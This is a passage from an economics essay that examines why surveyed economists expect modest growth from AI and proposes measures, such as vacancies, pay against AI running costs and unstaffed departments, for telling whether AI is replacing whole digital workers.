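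Karger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by breaking down the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030. About 84 percent comes from each economist's own uncertainty, 16 percent from disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to the economy, and only 0.3 percent from disagreement about how fast AI will progress.

The last figure is less striking than it looks. If you think rapid progress would add only about a point to growth, raising its probability from 7 percent to 20 percent moves your overall forecast by only about a tenth of a point. The same disagreement would matter enormously to people who expected tenfold growth. The scenarios were also broad, so two people could imagine quite different AI under the same label.

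Slow adoption was the reason economists gave most often. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which all took decades to raise productivity substantially. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres.

Output in Barnett's cautious case also depends heavily on displaced workers finding in-person jobs, and a 50-year-old bookkeeper may never become a nurse. But slow adjustment should raise unemployment or lead people to leave the workforce, and the economists expect unemployment of only 6 percent in 2050 even with rapid progress. They seem to expect most people to keep jobs that AI could do, or to find new ones fairly easily.

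Slow adoption is a good reason for modest forecasts for 2030, but a much weaker one for 2050, when employers would have had 20 years to use AI as cheap and reliable as their staff. One of Metaculus' professional forecasters argues that job losses could be slow, noting that employment of photographic process workers took five years to halve after their work was effectively obsolete. That pace is slow for a forecast about 2027 but more than fast enough to transform office work by 2050. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have relied too much on the historical charts in the survey. However likely the rapid scenario is, the economists' forecasts for it are probably too low.

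### Signs that AI is replacing whole workers

GDP and total employment would not clearly show that AI had begun replacing whole workers, because too many other things affect them. More specific measures would separate this replacement from the effects of AI that does only part of a job.

| What to measure | If AI does part of the job | If AI replaces whole workers |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancies in fully digital jobs | Fall mostly for juniors; firms still compete for experienced staff | Fall at every level, including for people who check AI's work, while output holds up |
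| Pay compared with AI's running cost | Pay can stay far above the cost of AI, or even rise | The gap closes, because pay falls or AI gets more expensive |
| Output with no staff | Stops, or gets steadily worse within days or weeks | Continues for months at normal quality |
| Human hours per unit of work, across the firm and its contractors | Fall, then level off above zero | Fall to almost nothing |
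| Share of all workers in digital jobs | May rise or fall, depending on demand | Falls |

Job vacancies are the easiest indicator to follow, because advertisements appear within days. But a fall in vacancies is easily misread, since firms may stop hiring because they expect better AI. A recession also cuts vacancies, but it usually cuts output at the same time.

Comparing pay with the price of AI gives a clearer sign of whether AI can replace whole workers. An hour of GPT-6 Astra costs less than a quarter as much as an hour of a US support representative's work. A gap like that can last for years if firms still need the representative for part of the job. If AI could do the whole job at that price, few employers would keep hiring people. Either pay would fall, or demand for AI would cause a chip shortage that raised AI's price towards the wage. The comparison has to include the cost of the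 AI's mistakes, and it works poorly in professions where the law requires a person.

The most direct evidence that AI can replace whole digital workers would be a department that keeps working without human staff. A firm could run its support desk without human representatives for three months, which is long enough for products and policies to change, and compare the share of cases resolved, complaints and customers lost with the previous three months. It would also have to count the time that managers, engineers and outside contractors spent keeping the desk running.
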